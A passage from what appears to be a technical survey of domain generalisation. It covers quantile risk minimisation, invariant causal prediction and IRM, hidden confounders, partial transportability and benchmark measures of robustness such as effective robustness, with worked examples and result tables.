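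Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* that replacing N environments of n examples each with one environment of Nn examples generally makes the bound worse. They conclude that keeping the environments separate is better than pooling them. The comparison is a good reason to collect data from more environments, but it is weak evidence against pooling, because pooling does not change how many environments the data came from.

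In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) prove a similar bound that also covers neural networks. Based on this bound, they recommend choosing a model's settings by testing on whole environments left out of training, because testing on new examples from the training environments overestimates how well the model will do in other environments. They also expect the best model for new environments to be simpler than the best one for familiar environments, because a model can overfit to the environments as well as to the examples.

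The same group, in Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, asked whether any method could do much better than ERM. For typical classes of models, the gap between ERM's average risk and that of the best model in the class shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With five hospitals and 10,000 patients from each, the two terms are 0.004 and 0.447. Doubling the number of patients per hospital leaves the second term at 0.447, while doubling the number of hospitals reduces it to 0.316. They prove that no method can beat this rate on the hardest problems. The result holds under covariate shift, even if the environments are also close together or all contain the same kinds of input.

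This helps explain why specialised methods have struggled to beat ERM, but it does not rule out useful improvements. Even if the complexity of the models falls exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, the upper and lower bounds are about a factor of ten apart. The lower bound also applies to the hardest problem in each setting, which may not resemble the problem the developer faces.

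Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of environments needed. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, study a simple model with useful features and a larger number, d, of misleading ones. With d or fewer training environments, ERM can do no better than random guessing when the misleading features reverse their relationship to the label. For a method that repeatedly discards features whose distribution varies between environments, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d. The method relies on the useful features having the same distribution, given the label, in every environment, and the theory assumes unlimited data from each.

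### The worst environment

A model can have a low average error and still fail completely in some environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives the example of a model with an average error of 25% that is always right in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. One response is to minimise the highest risk over an uncertainty set ℰ that contains every environment the model might encounter.

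The training data cover only some members of ℰ. Without restrictions on how environments differ, an unseen one could have any relationship between inputs and labels, so the earlier two-worlds argument applies and no learner can solve the problem. Using Π to exclude environments with zero probability helps little, because an environment with a one-in-a-million probability can still determine the maximum.

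Restrictions make the problem solvable, but the answer may depend on rare conditions. When m is at most 0.3, B has the lower maximum error, even though A is more accurate in 77% of places if m is distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.3.

### Requiring success in most environments

Eastwood and colleagues propose an objective between the average and the worst case. Once an environment is a random draw, a model's risk in it is a random number, and the distribution of that number is the model's risk distribution. The user chooses a probability α, and training looks for the model with the lowest α-quantile of risk:

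$$\min_f\ q_\alpha(f), \qquad q_\alpha(f) = \inf\Big\{t : \Pr_{e\sim\Pi}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

For example, if q₀.₉(f) is 12%, the model's error is at most 12% in at least 90% of environments. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, ignoring environments with zero probability. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, which equals the average if the risk distribution is symmetric. Quantile risk minimisation uses only one number per environment, the model's risk, so it does not require a description of Π, which might involve scanners, diets and staffing.

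In the cow and camel example, both error rates rise with m, so the 90% quantile of each is its value at m = 0.27, the 90% quantile of m. These values are 12.3% for A and 11.2% for B, so B is better by the 90% quantile, although A is better on average under the same Π. B has the lower α-quantile for every α above about 0.77.

### Estimating a tail from a few risks

The developer has one estimated risk per training environment, and the simplest estimate of a quantile uses those values directly. With five environments, the estimated 90% quantile is the highest of the five risks. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is in the worst tenth of environments, in which case the estimate is too low. In the example, this method wrongly chooses A when all five places have m below 0.23, which happens 27% of the time.

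Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the risks with kernel density estimation. They replace each observed risk with a small bell curve centred on it and average the curves. The average has a tail beyond the highest observed risk, so the estimate allows for future environments worse than any in training. As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile grows without limit. A standard rule sets the width of the curves, and different rules amount to different assumptions about how likely very high risks are.

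A simpler version fits a single normal distribution to the risks and estimates the α-quantile as the mean plus about 1.28 standard deviations for α = 0.9, or 2.33 for α = 0.99. Li and colleagues instead use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and bounds the α-quantile by the mean plus √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations. The table compares the two methods when m is uniform between 0 and 0.3, using the true mean and standard deviation of each error rate.

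| | A, 90% quantile | B, 90% quantile | A, 99% quantile | B, 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 12.3% | 11.2% | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| Normal estimate | 11.9% | 11.1% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Cantelli bound | 17.6% | 12.9% | 40.4% | 20.1% |

The normal estimate is close at 90%, but at 99% it gives A an error rate higher than any that can occur. Cantelli's bound is safe but very loose. B is the better choice in all three rows, so even a rough allowance for variation between places leads to the right choice here.

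Smoothing can also miss high-risk places entirely. Suppose that one place in fifty has m = 0.9, where A's error rate is 36.2%, and that m is uniform between 0 and 0.3 in the rest. The true 99% quantile of A's error rate is then 36.2%. Five training places would include none of the unusual ones 90% of the time, and nothing in the error rates from ordinary places would reveal that the unusual ones exist.

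Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true quantile as the number of environments and the number of examples in each increase. More examples make the estimate of each environment's risk more accurate, while more environments make it less likely that, for example, the estimated 90% quantile is really the 75% quantile. They acknowledge that with few environments, α still controls how cautious the model is but no longer has a precise interpretation.

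Li and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the average should also suit the worst case, because their bound for individual environments rises whenever their bound on the average does. This reasoning replaces the variance between environments with a limit based on the average, so following it would mean choosing A over B, even though B has the lower 90% quantile and the lower maximum.

### Results with many environments and with few

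The most informative test of quantile risk minimisation used iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs in which each camera is an environment. The task is to identify 182 animal species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Training | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
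| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training with α = 0.9 gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training with α = 0.99 gave the lowest 99% quantile, as intended. The match was weaker for lower values of α, since α = 0.5 did not give the lowest median. Surprisingly, the method also beat ERM on the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or may be harder than the training cameras and not come from the same Π.

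In a second test, models predicted properties of molecules, with 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments. ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051, compared with 0.053 for α = 0.99. Using α = 0.99 reduced the 99% quantile only from 0.49 to 0.46, but it reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16. The environments contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst loss may depend on very few molecules.

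Most benchmarks have far fewer environments. The five datasets from the DomainBed collection have four or six each, which Eastwood and colleagues consider too few to compare quantiles meaningfully. They instead reported average accuracy, which was 64.1% for their method, 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL, which makes features similar across environments.

The largest gain from quantile training came on a coloured version of MNIST with only two training environments. Colour helps predict a digit's class in training but is misleading in the test environment. Quantile training after an initial period of ERM was 71.4% accurate, compared with 27.9% for ERM alone. Two training environments could not have shown how likely such a reversal was. The method succeeded because an α close to 1 favours models with equal risk in every training environment, which here meant ignoring colour. This relies more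 on assuming a stable causal relationship than on estimating Π.

### Does Π exist?

Π has a clear meaning if someone actually draws the environments at random. Eastwood and colleagues suggest selecting 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired α, and then deploying the model in all US hospitals. Π then gives every US hospital equal weight, and the guarantee concerns the share of hospitals where the model works. If the model fails in 10% of hospitals and these are large, they could treat far more than 10% of patients. A developer who cares about the share of patients would have to weight the hospitals by size, which gives a different Π.

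Developers rarely collect data this way. They usually get it from hospitals that keep good records and agree to share them, and rural clinics may have no chance of selection. Hospitals also share suppliers and funders, so their data may not be independent. A Π that also covered future scanners would have to be based on somebody's opinion about the future, and today's hospitals are not draws from it.

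A small sample of environments, even a random one, provides little information about rare environments. If a finished model does well in all of five randomly chosen hospitals that were not used in its training, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in at most 45% of hospitals. If it does well in all of 100 such hospitals, the limit falls to 3%.

Training also requires environments, and Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse how many. They want a model whose error is at most τ in all but a small fraction of the environments in Π, and they assume that some candidate model has an error of at most τ − α in every environment. Here α is the gap between the two error thresholds and is unrelated to the quantile. The number of environments needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of splitting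 the set in two, some candidate has an error below τ − α in every environment in the first part and above τ in every environment in the second.

Shattering k environments takes at least 2ᵏ candidates, so the dimension is at most 1 if A and B are the only candidates. For a class with VC dimension d, the dimension over environments is at most of order d log(1/α), and some classes and environments reach that order. If the environments are similar enough, it is 1 even for a complex class. A few environments can therefore be enough, but the developer has to know how the others differ before relying on this.

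Other recent results separate the number of environments from the amount of data in each. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a requirement for each quantity, and both requirements hold for any Π. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that more environments reduce the number of examples needed from each, but only down to a fixed minimum. It also reports that a few training environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently from one another.

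In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues drop the distribution Π and let an adversary choose both the observed and the new hospitals. No fixed error rate is then achievable, so they set a relative goal. They eliminate every candidate model whose error exceeds a limit β at any observed hospital. At any new hospital, the chosen model must do nearly as well as the worst remaining candidate.

Suppose the observed places have values of m from 0 to 0.2, and β is 11%. Neither A nor B is ruled out, because their maximum errors in those places are 9.6% and 10.4%. In a new place with m = 0.5, their errors are 21% and 14%, so the guarantee only limits error to slightly more than 21%, and either model satisfies it. The guarantee is informative when the observed places rule out every model that would fail in the new one, and is otherwise very weak.

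The total data needed to meet this goal can grow in proportion to the number of observed hospitals. If a surviving model may exceed β at 1% of the hospitals, the total no longer depends on their number. When Π does exist, models that pass this relaxed test also do well at most new hospitals drawn from Π, but the number of observed hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. In the worst case, a labelled sample from the new hospital reduces the data needed from the others only once it is large enough to train a model on its own.

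## Relationships assumed to hold in every environment

A developer with data from several environments can also assume that some relationship between inputs and label is the same in all of them, and look for it. This does not require knowing Π or estimating how often each kind of environment occurs. Suppose m, the share of unusual pairings, is 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. An animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.9 in the first place and 0.8 in the second, but an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in both. Two places are enough to suggest that a classifier should use shape and ignore background. The developer hopes shape will still be reliable in a third place where m is 0.9.

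### Causal graphs and interventions

The usual argument for this assumption is causal. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the equation for scan readings changes but the biology of the disease does not.

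In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. One can think of X₁ as exposure to a pollutant, Y as the severity of a disease and X₂ as a scan reading:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The task is to predict Y. The best prediction from both variables is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2,$$

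so the weight on the scan is 0.91 when σ² = 10 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. The best prediction from exposure alone is X₁ itself, whatever σ² is.

The stable rule is far less accurate in ordinary conditions. At σ² = 10 its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both variables. If a faulty scanner reports 0 for every patient, the stable rule's error stays at 10 and the other rule's error rises to 18.3. If a scanner adds a constant to every reading, the other rule's error grows without limit as the constant increases. Arjovsky and colleagues count all such changes as possible environments and minimise the highest risk, so for them only the stable rule is acceptable. A user who cares about average error might prefer the other rule. If a reading of 0 is the only possible fault, that rule has the lower average error unless more than half of hospitals have faulty scanners.

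### Searching for the direct causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction. In its main version, the label in environment e follows

$$Y_e = \sum_{j\in S^*}\gamma_j X_{e,j} + \varepsilon_e,$$

where S* is the set of direct causes. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the causes. The inputs may have any distribution. The method has three steps:

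1. For every subset of the input variables, predict Y from that subset by linear regression.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across environments, and reject the subset if they do not.
3. Report the variables that belong to all the surviving subsets.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the chance of reporting any variable outside S* is also at most 5%. This is because S* survives its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, any variable common to all the surviving subsets must belong to S*.

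The method may also identify no causes. With one environment, there is no variation across environments to test, so even the empty subset survives. If two recorded variables are nearly interchangeable, two subsets that each contain one of them may survive and have no variable in common. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the method could identify with unlimited data. In the linear Gaussian case, experiments that set each input in turn to a value other than its mean are enough to identify all the causes.

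The developer does not need to know what changed between environments. They may even create environments by splitting one dataset on a variable that the label does not affect, such as something recorded before the disease began, but they may not split on the label or its consequences. Searching through subsets of variables takes a lot of computation, since 20 variables already have about a million subsets. The search also requires variables that could plausibly be causes, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

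### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such inputs. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w, \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires that, given the features, the same classifier be the best in every training environment. For losses such as squared error, this means that the average label for given features must be the same in all of these environments. In the cow example, background violates the constraint because the average label for a given background differs between environments.

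Minimising the highest risk over the training environments would not achieve the same result. Like the worst-group objective, it can be equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the risks. In the medical example, minimising any weighted average of the risks in the environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 produces a rule that relies heavily on the scan.

The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes it hard to train with. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

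$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here Φ makes the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the risk in some environment, the derivative there is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

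### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a synthetic task, Colored MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured each picture red or green according to its label, but the colour did not match the label for 20% of pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

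| Training | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came fairly close to the network that never saw colour. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's settings were arbitrary. When they compared the two methods using random settings and a squared loss, IRM still clearly had the lower test loss. But when they chose the settings using only the training environments, as a developer would have to, the resulting model did worse than one that always outputs zero.

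The design of the task also favours ignoring colour. A classifier that uses only colour beats the 75% ceiling in any environment where colour disagrees with the label less than a quarter of the time, which includes both training environments. Ignoring colour gives up that extra accuracy, which makes sense only if one expects the correlation between colour and label to weaken a good deal or reverse.

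### What the assumptions rule out

Both methods assume that the causes of the label have the same average effect on it in every environment. Environments may differ in how the inputs arise, and IRM also lets the amount of noise in the label vary within limits. The assumption of equal average effects fails in the earlier example, where states have different eligibility rules for food stamps.

The inputs must also contain the relevant causes, or at least enough information to recover them. However, Peters and colleagues extend their guarantee to models where a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, provided the hidden variable has the same distribution in every environment.

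Finally, the environments must differ enough to expose the unstable relationships. Two random halves of one dataset do not count as two environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to all environments if there are enough training environments, but the number needed grows with the number of inputs. They call this theorem pessimistic because two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

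### Coincidences between environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments a linear problem needs. In their model, stable features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the other features' averages for each label vary with the environment.

Suppose, for example, that two misleading features have equal noise. In one environment they average 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. In another they average 3 and 1 for cows, and −3 and −1 for camels. Each feature's relationship to the label varies, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments. A predictor that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk than one that ignores it. In a third environment, where the features average −2 and −1 for cows, the sum averages −3, which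 wrongly suggests camels.

Data from the third place would have exposed the coincidence. In general, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that linear IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than misleading features. If there are fewer environments, then except in special cases its best solution relies on misleading features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Photographs may have a great many misleading features, while most benchmarks have only a handful of environments.

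For nonlinear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all inputs like those in training, and all features elsewhere. In high dimensions, its IRM penalty is almost zero. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough. This proves that the penalty cannot exclude such a predictor, but not that training would produce one. The reason resembles the two-worlds argument, in that data from the training environments barely constrain how a flexible model behaves far from them.

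### Failures of the practical penalty

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would help, which is a weaker condition than the original constraint. Kamath and colleagues compare the two in a version of Colored MNIST with just two inputs, the digit's class and its colour. Under the original noise levels, the weaker condition leads to the right predictor. They then change the noise so that the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and the colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table shows squared losses, including the loss in a test environment where the colour disagrees 90% of the time.

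| Method | Colour disagrees 20% | Colour disagrees 25% | Colour disagrees 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rescaling test only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rescaling test leads to a predictor that relies on colour even more than ERM does. Adding training environments does not help as long as colour disagrees less than 28% of the time in each. This reliance on colour harms confidence but not accuracy, since the first three predictors in the table all choose the label that the digit indicates. In experiments with neural networks, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss under these conditions.

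Limited data are also a problem, because random variation makes every correlation in a sample differ slightly between environments. Requiring exact invariance may therefore leave no useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues show this by changing the disagreement rates of three environments by about half a percentage point. The strict version of the rescaling test then allows only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

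A shift in the stable features themselves can also cause problems, even though it is harmless in principle. The share of smokers may differ between hospitals while the effect of smoking on lung cancer stays the same. Suppose the correct predictor is wrong about 5% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers. Its error rate is 7.5% at a hospital where a tenth of the patients smoke and 17.5% where half do. Risk extrapolation, a method related to IRM, penalises differences in risk between environments, so it would penalise the correct predictor here. The quantile method of Eastwood and colleagues can have the same problem when α is close to 1.

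In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) propose reweighting the examples so that the stable features have the same distribution in each environment, and then comparing risks. In the example, both hospitals would then have the same weighted share of smokers, and the correct predictor would pass. They prove that this removes the misleading features in linear regression, but again only when there are more environments than misleading features. Developers also have to learn which features are stable and estimate their distribution at the same time.

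### Ordinary training and non-causal variables

IRM and related methods have not shown a general advantage in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for unseen environments on the DomainBed collection. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ERM with current networks and data augmentation performed as well as the best of these methods. Earlier comparisons seem to have lacked careful tuning. The later DomainBed averages from Eastwood and colleagues are consistent with these findings. One objection is that such benchmarks contain few of the spurious correlations that IRM targets.

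IRM helps on some datasets with a strong and known spurious correlation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report a worst-group accuracy of 74% for IRM on a strongly biased version of Waterbirds, compared with 68% for ERM and 79% for group DRO. When they removed the bias from the data, the three methods scored 86%, 84% and 87%, so removing the bias improved ERM's accuracy more than switching to IRM or group DRO did.

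Arjovsky and colleagues themselves gave a reason to expect ERM to do well on photographs. The relationship between a whole photograph and its label is often stable across environments, so a flexible model that fits data from enough of them may learn that relationship without a special penalty.

That explanation does not apply to tabular data, where the results are less favorable to causal methods. According to Reddy and colleagues, Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables in 16 tabular datasets into causes of the label, arguable causes, effects of the label and other variables with a spurious relationship to it. Models that used all the variables outperformed models restricted to the causes or arguable causes, both on data like the training data and on shifted data. If non-causal variables were mainly a source of fragility, the restricted models should have done better on the shifted data.

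### Hidden causes that change between environments

Reddy and colleagues attribute both findings to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both inputs and labels and can produce every type of shift at once. When the distribution of such a variable U changes, every relationship among the recorded variables may change too. The joint distribution of inputs and labels for a given value of U stays fixed, but a method without data on U cannot use this.

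A simulation illustrates the problem. Y rises with X inside every environment but falls as X rises in the pooled data, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A linear regression on X learned the wrong direction, and IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the mean and spread of X, recovered the right direction. Adding a variable related to U improved the predictions further.

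A variable that has no effect on the label can still help a model, as the earlier example of an unrecorded factor shows. The factor raised the chance of a positive label from 20% to 80%, and the share of people with it fell from 75% in the first place to 25% in the second, so the accuracy of a model that uses only the records falls from 65% to 35%. If the model can also use a non-causal variable W that matches the hidden factor 90% of the time in both places, it can predict a positive label exactly when W is present and be right 74% of the time in both.

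An invariance test would nevertheless reject W, because 78% of people with W have positive labels in the training data and 65% do in the new place. Dropping W does not produce an invariant relationship either, since the overall share of positive labels also changes. ERM imposes no such test, so it would use W and do better in both places than a model without W.

This account fits the finding from US income data that recording English proficiency removed most of the accuracy loss between California and Puerto Rico. However, a particular non-causal variable may not help. If W came from a scanner that the new hospital had replaced, it could cause errors instead, as the scan did in the first example.

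### Guarantees from a partly known graph

Supporters of causal methods can accept these results and still defend causal reasoning, because it requires someone to say which mechanisms may change, not that a model use only causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) specifies these mechanisms with a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between a training environment and the new one.

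They give an example with ten binary causes of the label and a hidden disturbance that flips the label 20% of the time. A recorded variable, W, almost always reveals the disturbance in the training environments but gives no information about it in the new environment. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the label. In every environment, Z copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The table gives the reported error rates of three classifiers.

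| Inputs used | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causes-only classifier is perfectly stable, but in the new environment its error is five times that of the classifier that uses Z. Z is safe to use because its mechanism stays the same. That fact has to come from the diagram, because the training data would look the same if the mechanism were about to change.

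Even with a correct diagram, the training data may not determine a classifier's risk in the new environment. Partial transportability methods therefore find the highest risk among all the causal models that agree with both the diagram and the training data. If the diagram in the cow and camel example allows only the choice of background to change, m can take any value, and the highest possible error is 40% for classifier A and 20% for classifier B. The worst-group objective gave the same figures, but here they follow from a stated assumption about what can change.

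Jalaldoust and colleagues provide methods for calculating such bounds, including one based on neural networks, and for finding a classifier with a low bound. The methods do not assume a particular form for the equations. More data from the training environments cannot remove the uncertainty caused by a mechanism that can change. The bound is also only as trustworthy as the diagram. This is a serious limitation for photographs, because nobody can draw a diagram that connects the pixels to the label.

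### When a learner can remove a spurious correlation

Zhou and colleagues study what a learner can achieve when it has no diagram and must find the stable features from the data. They analyse linear models in which k of d dimensions are stable, and use a number γ to measure how much the environments differ. γ is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a misleading feature when the stable features are held equal. In their main model, if the misleading features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, the learner cannot identify the stable features, however much data it has.

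When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each of N environments is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{N\gamma^2}.$$

Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data requirement, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. A few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. But the differences must cover every misleading direction, and the general guarantee needs at least d − k + 1 environments. With 4 stable dimensions out of 20, that is 17, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Fewer can be enough if the misleading features vary in a simple pattern. In a simulation, an algorithm identified 20% of the stable features when γ was 0.1, the same share that guessing 4 of the 20 features at random would give, and 100% when γ was 0.6.

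Computing time can be an obstacle even when the data are sufficient. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments where an exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. They do not derive this assumption from more established ones, and their result concerns the worst case. Fast methods work if, for example, only a few inputs matter, or if the misleading features can be identified because their correlations vary between environments. On simulated data designed to contain many nearly stable features, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

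Their experiments on real images are harder to interpret. On a version of Colored MNIST whose two training environments had the same correlation between colour and label, IRM still had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (61% against 54%). IRM had no variation in the correlation to detect, so the gain must have come from something else. Perhaps the penalty stopped the network from fitting the training data so closely.

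Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using any of these methods, practitioners measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. If most of the correlations hardly vary, they advise collecting data from more diverse environments before collecting more from similar ones. This check can reveal only correlations that differ among the observed environments. A scan reading that tracks the disease equally well at every training hospital will pass the check, even if it tracks the disease less well on the next hospital's scanner.

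## Measuring robustness with benchmark datasets

Researchers measure robustness without an agreed definition of it. They collect a test set from a new source, run many models on it and report each model's average accuracy. Each score covers only one test distribution Q, so any claim about natural shifts in general requires comparing many test sets.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, one of the most influential of these test sets, by repeating as closely as they could the process that produced ImageNet's test set. The small differences that remained were enough to lower the accuracy of every ordinary model that Taori and colleagues later tested. People classify both sets about equally well, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognise.

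WILDS (2021) moved closer to practical applications with ten real-world datasets, including camera-trap pictures (iWildCam), tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17), satellite images from different years and regions (FMoW) and online comments that mention different demographic groups (CivilComments). According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), even methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still had substantial performance gaps on WILDS. The other standard collection is DomainBed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that well-tuned ERM matched the specialised methods on it.

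### Effective robustness

A model's score on a shifted test set depends on both how good the model is in general and how well it copes with the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14.

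The size of the drop is not a good measure either, because the drop to expect depends on where a model starts. They therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let acc₁ and acc₂ be a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets, and let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy x typically reach. Then

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

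Researchers estimate β by converting the two accuracies of many ordinary models to the logit scale, log(x/(1 − x)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and then fitting a straight line. Suppose the shift lowers every ordinary model's accuracy by 0.54 on this scale. An ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy would then have 70% accuracy under the shift, and one with 90% would have 84%. Against this baseline, the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −8.

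This measure is useful for judging a training technique, but it is a poor guide for choosing which of the two models to use on the shifted data, since 76% accuracy is still better than 75%. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted data when a technique is applied to it. They want a useful technique to score above zero on both measures.

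Effective and relative robustness can differ sharply. On one collection of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points for the shift from a chosen frame to the worst of its neighbours. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, because they were much less accurate on the chosen frames.

### A comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic. They fitted the baselines to 78 ordinary models. Another 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation.

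On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly for the ordinary models (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the robustness techniques made little difference. Robustness to synthetic shifts was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across models, the correlation was only 0.24 for effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 for a measure based on PGD attacks. These correlations are weak partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little, with few models more than a point or two from the baseline. But the other natural test sets led to similar conclusions, and no single corruption or attack consistently predicted effective robustness across them.

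The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and its effect on ImageNetV2 was small and uneven.

| Model | Training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures held by Google | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | −0.2 points |

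The largest dataset did not give the largest gain, and of two models trained on the same extra images, one landed above the baseline and the other below it. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 the baseline predicted. Taori and colleagues concluded that data alone would probably not close the gap.

Synthetic robustness did help on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on this dataset. Extra data again helped most, with gains of up to 29.1 points. Whether a technique appears useful can therefore depend on the natural test set.

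### Accuracy on the line

Straight lines like those in these plots turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data like the training data and on shifted data. They used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

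| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
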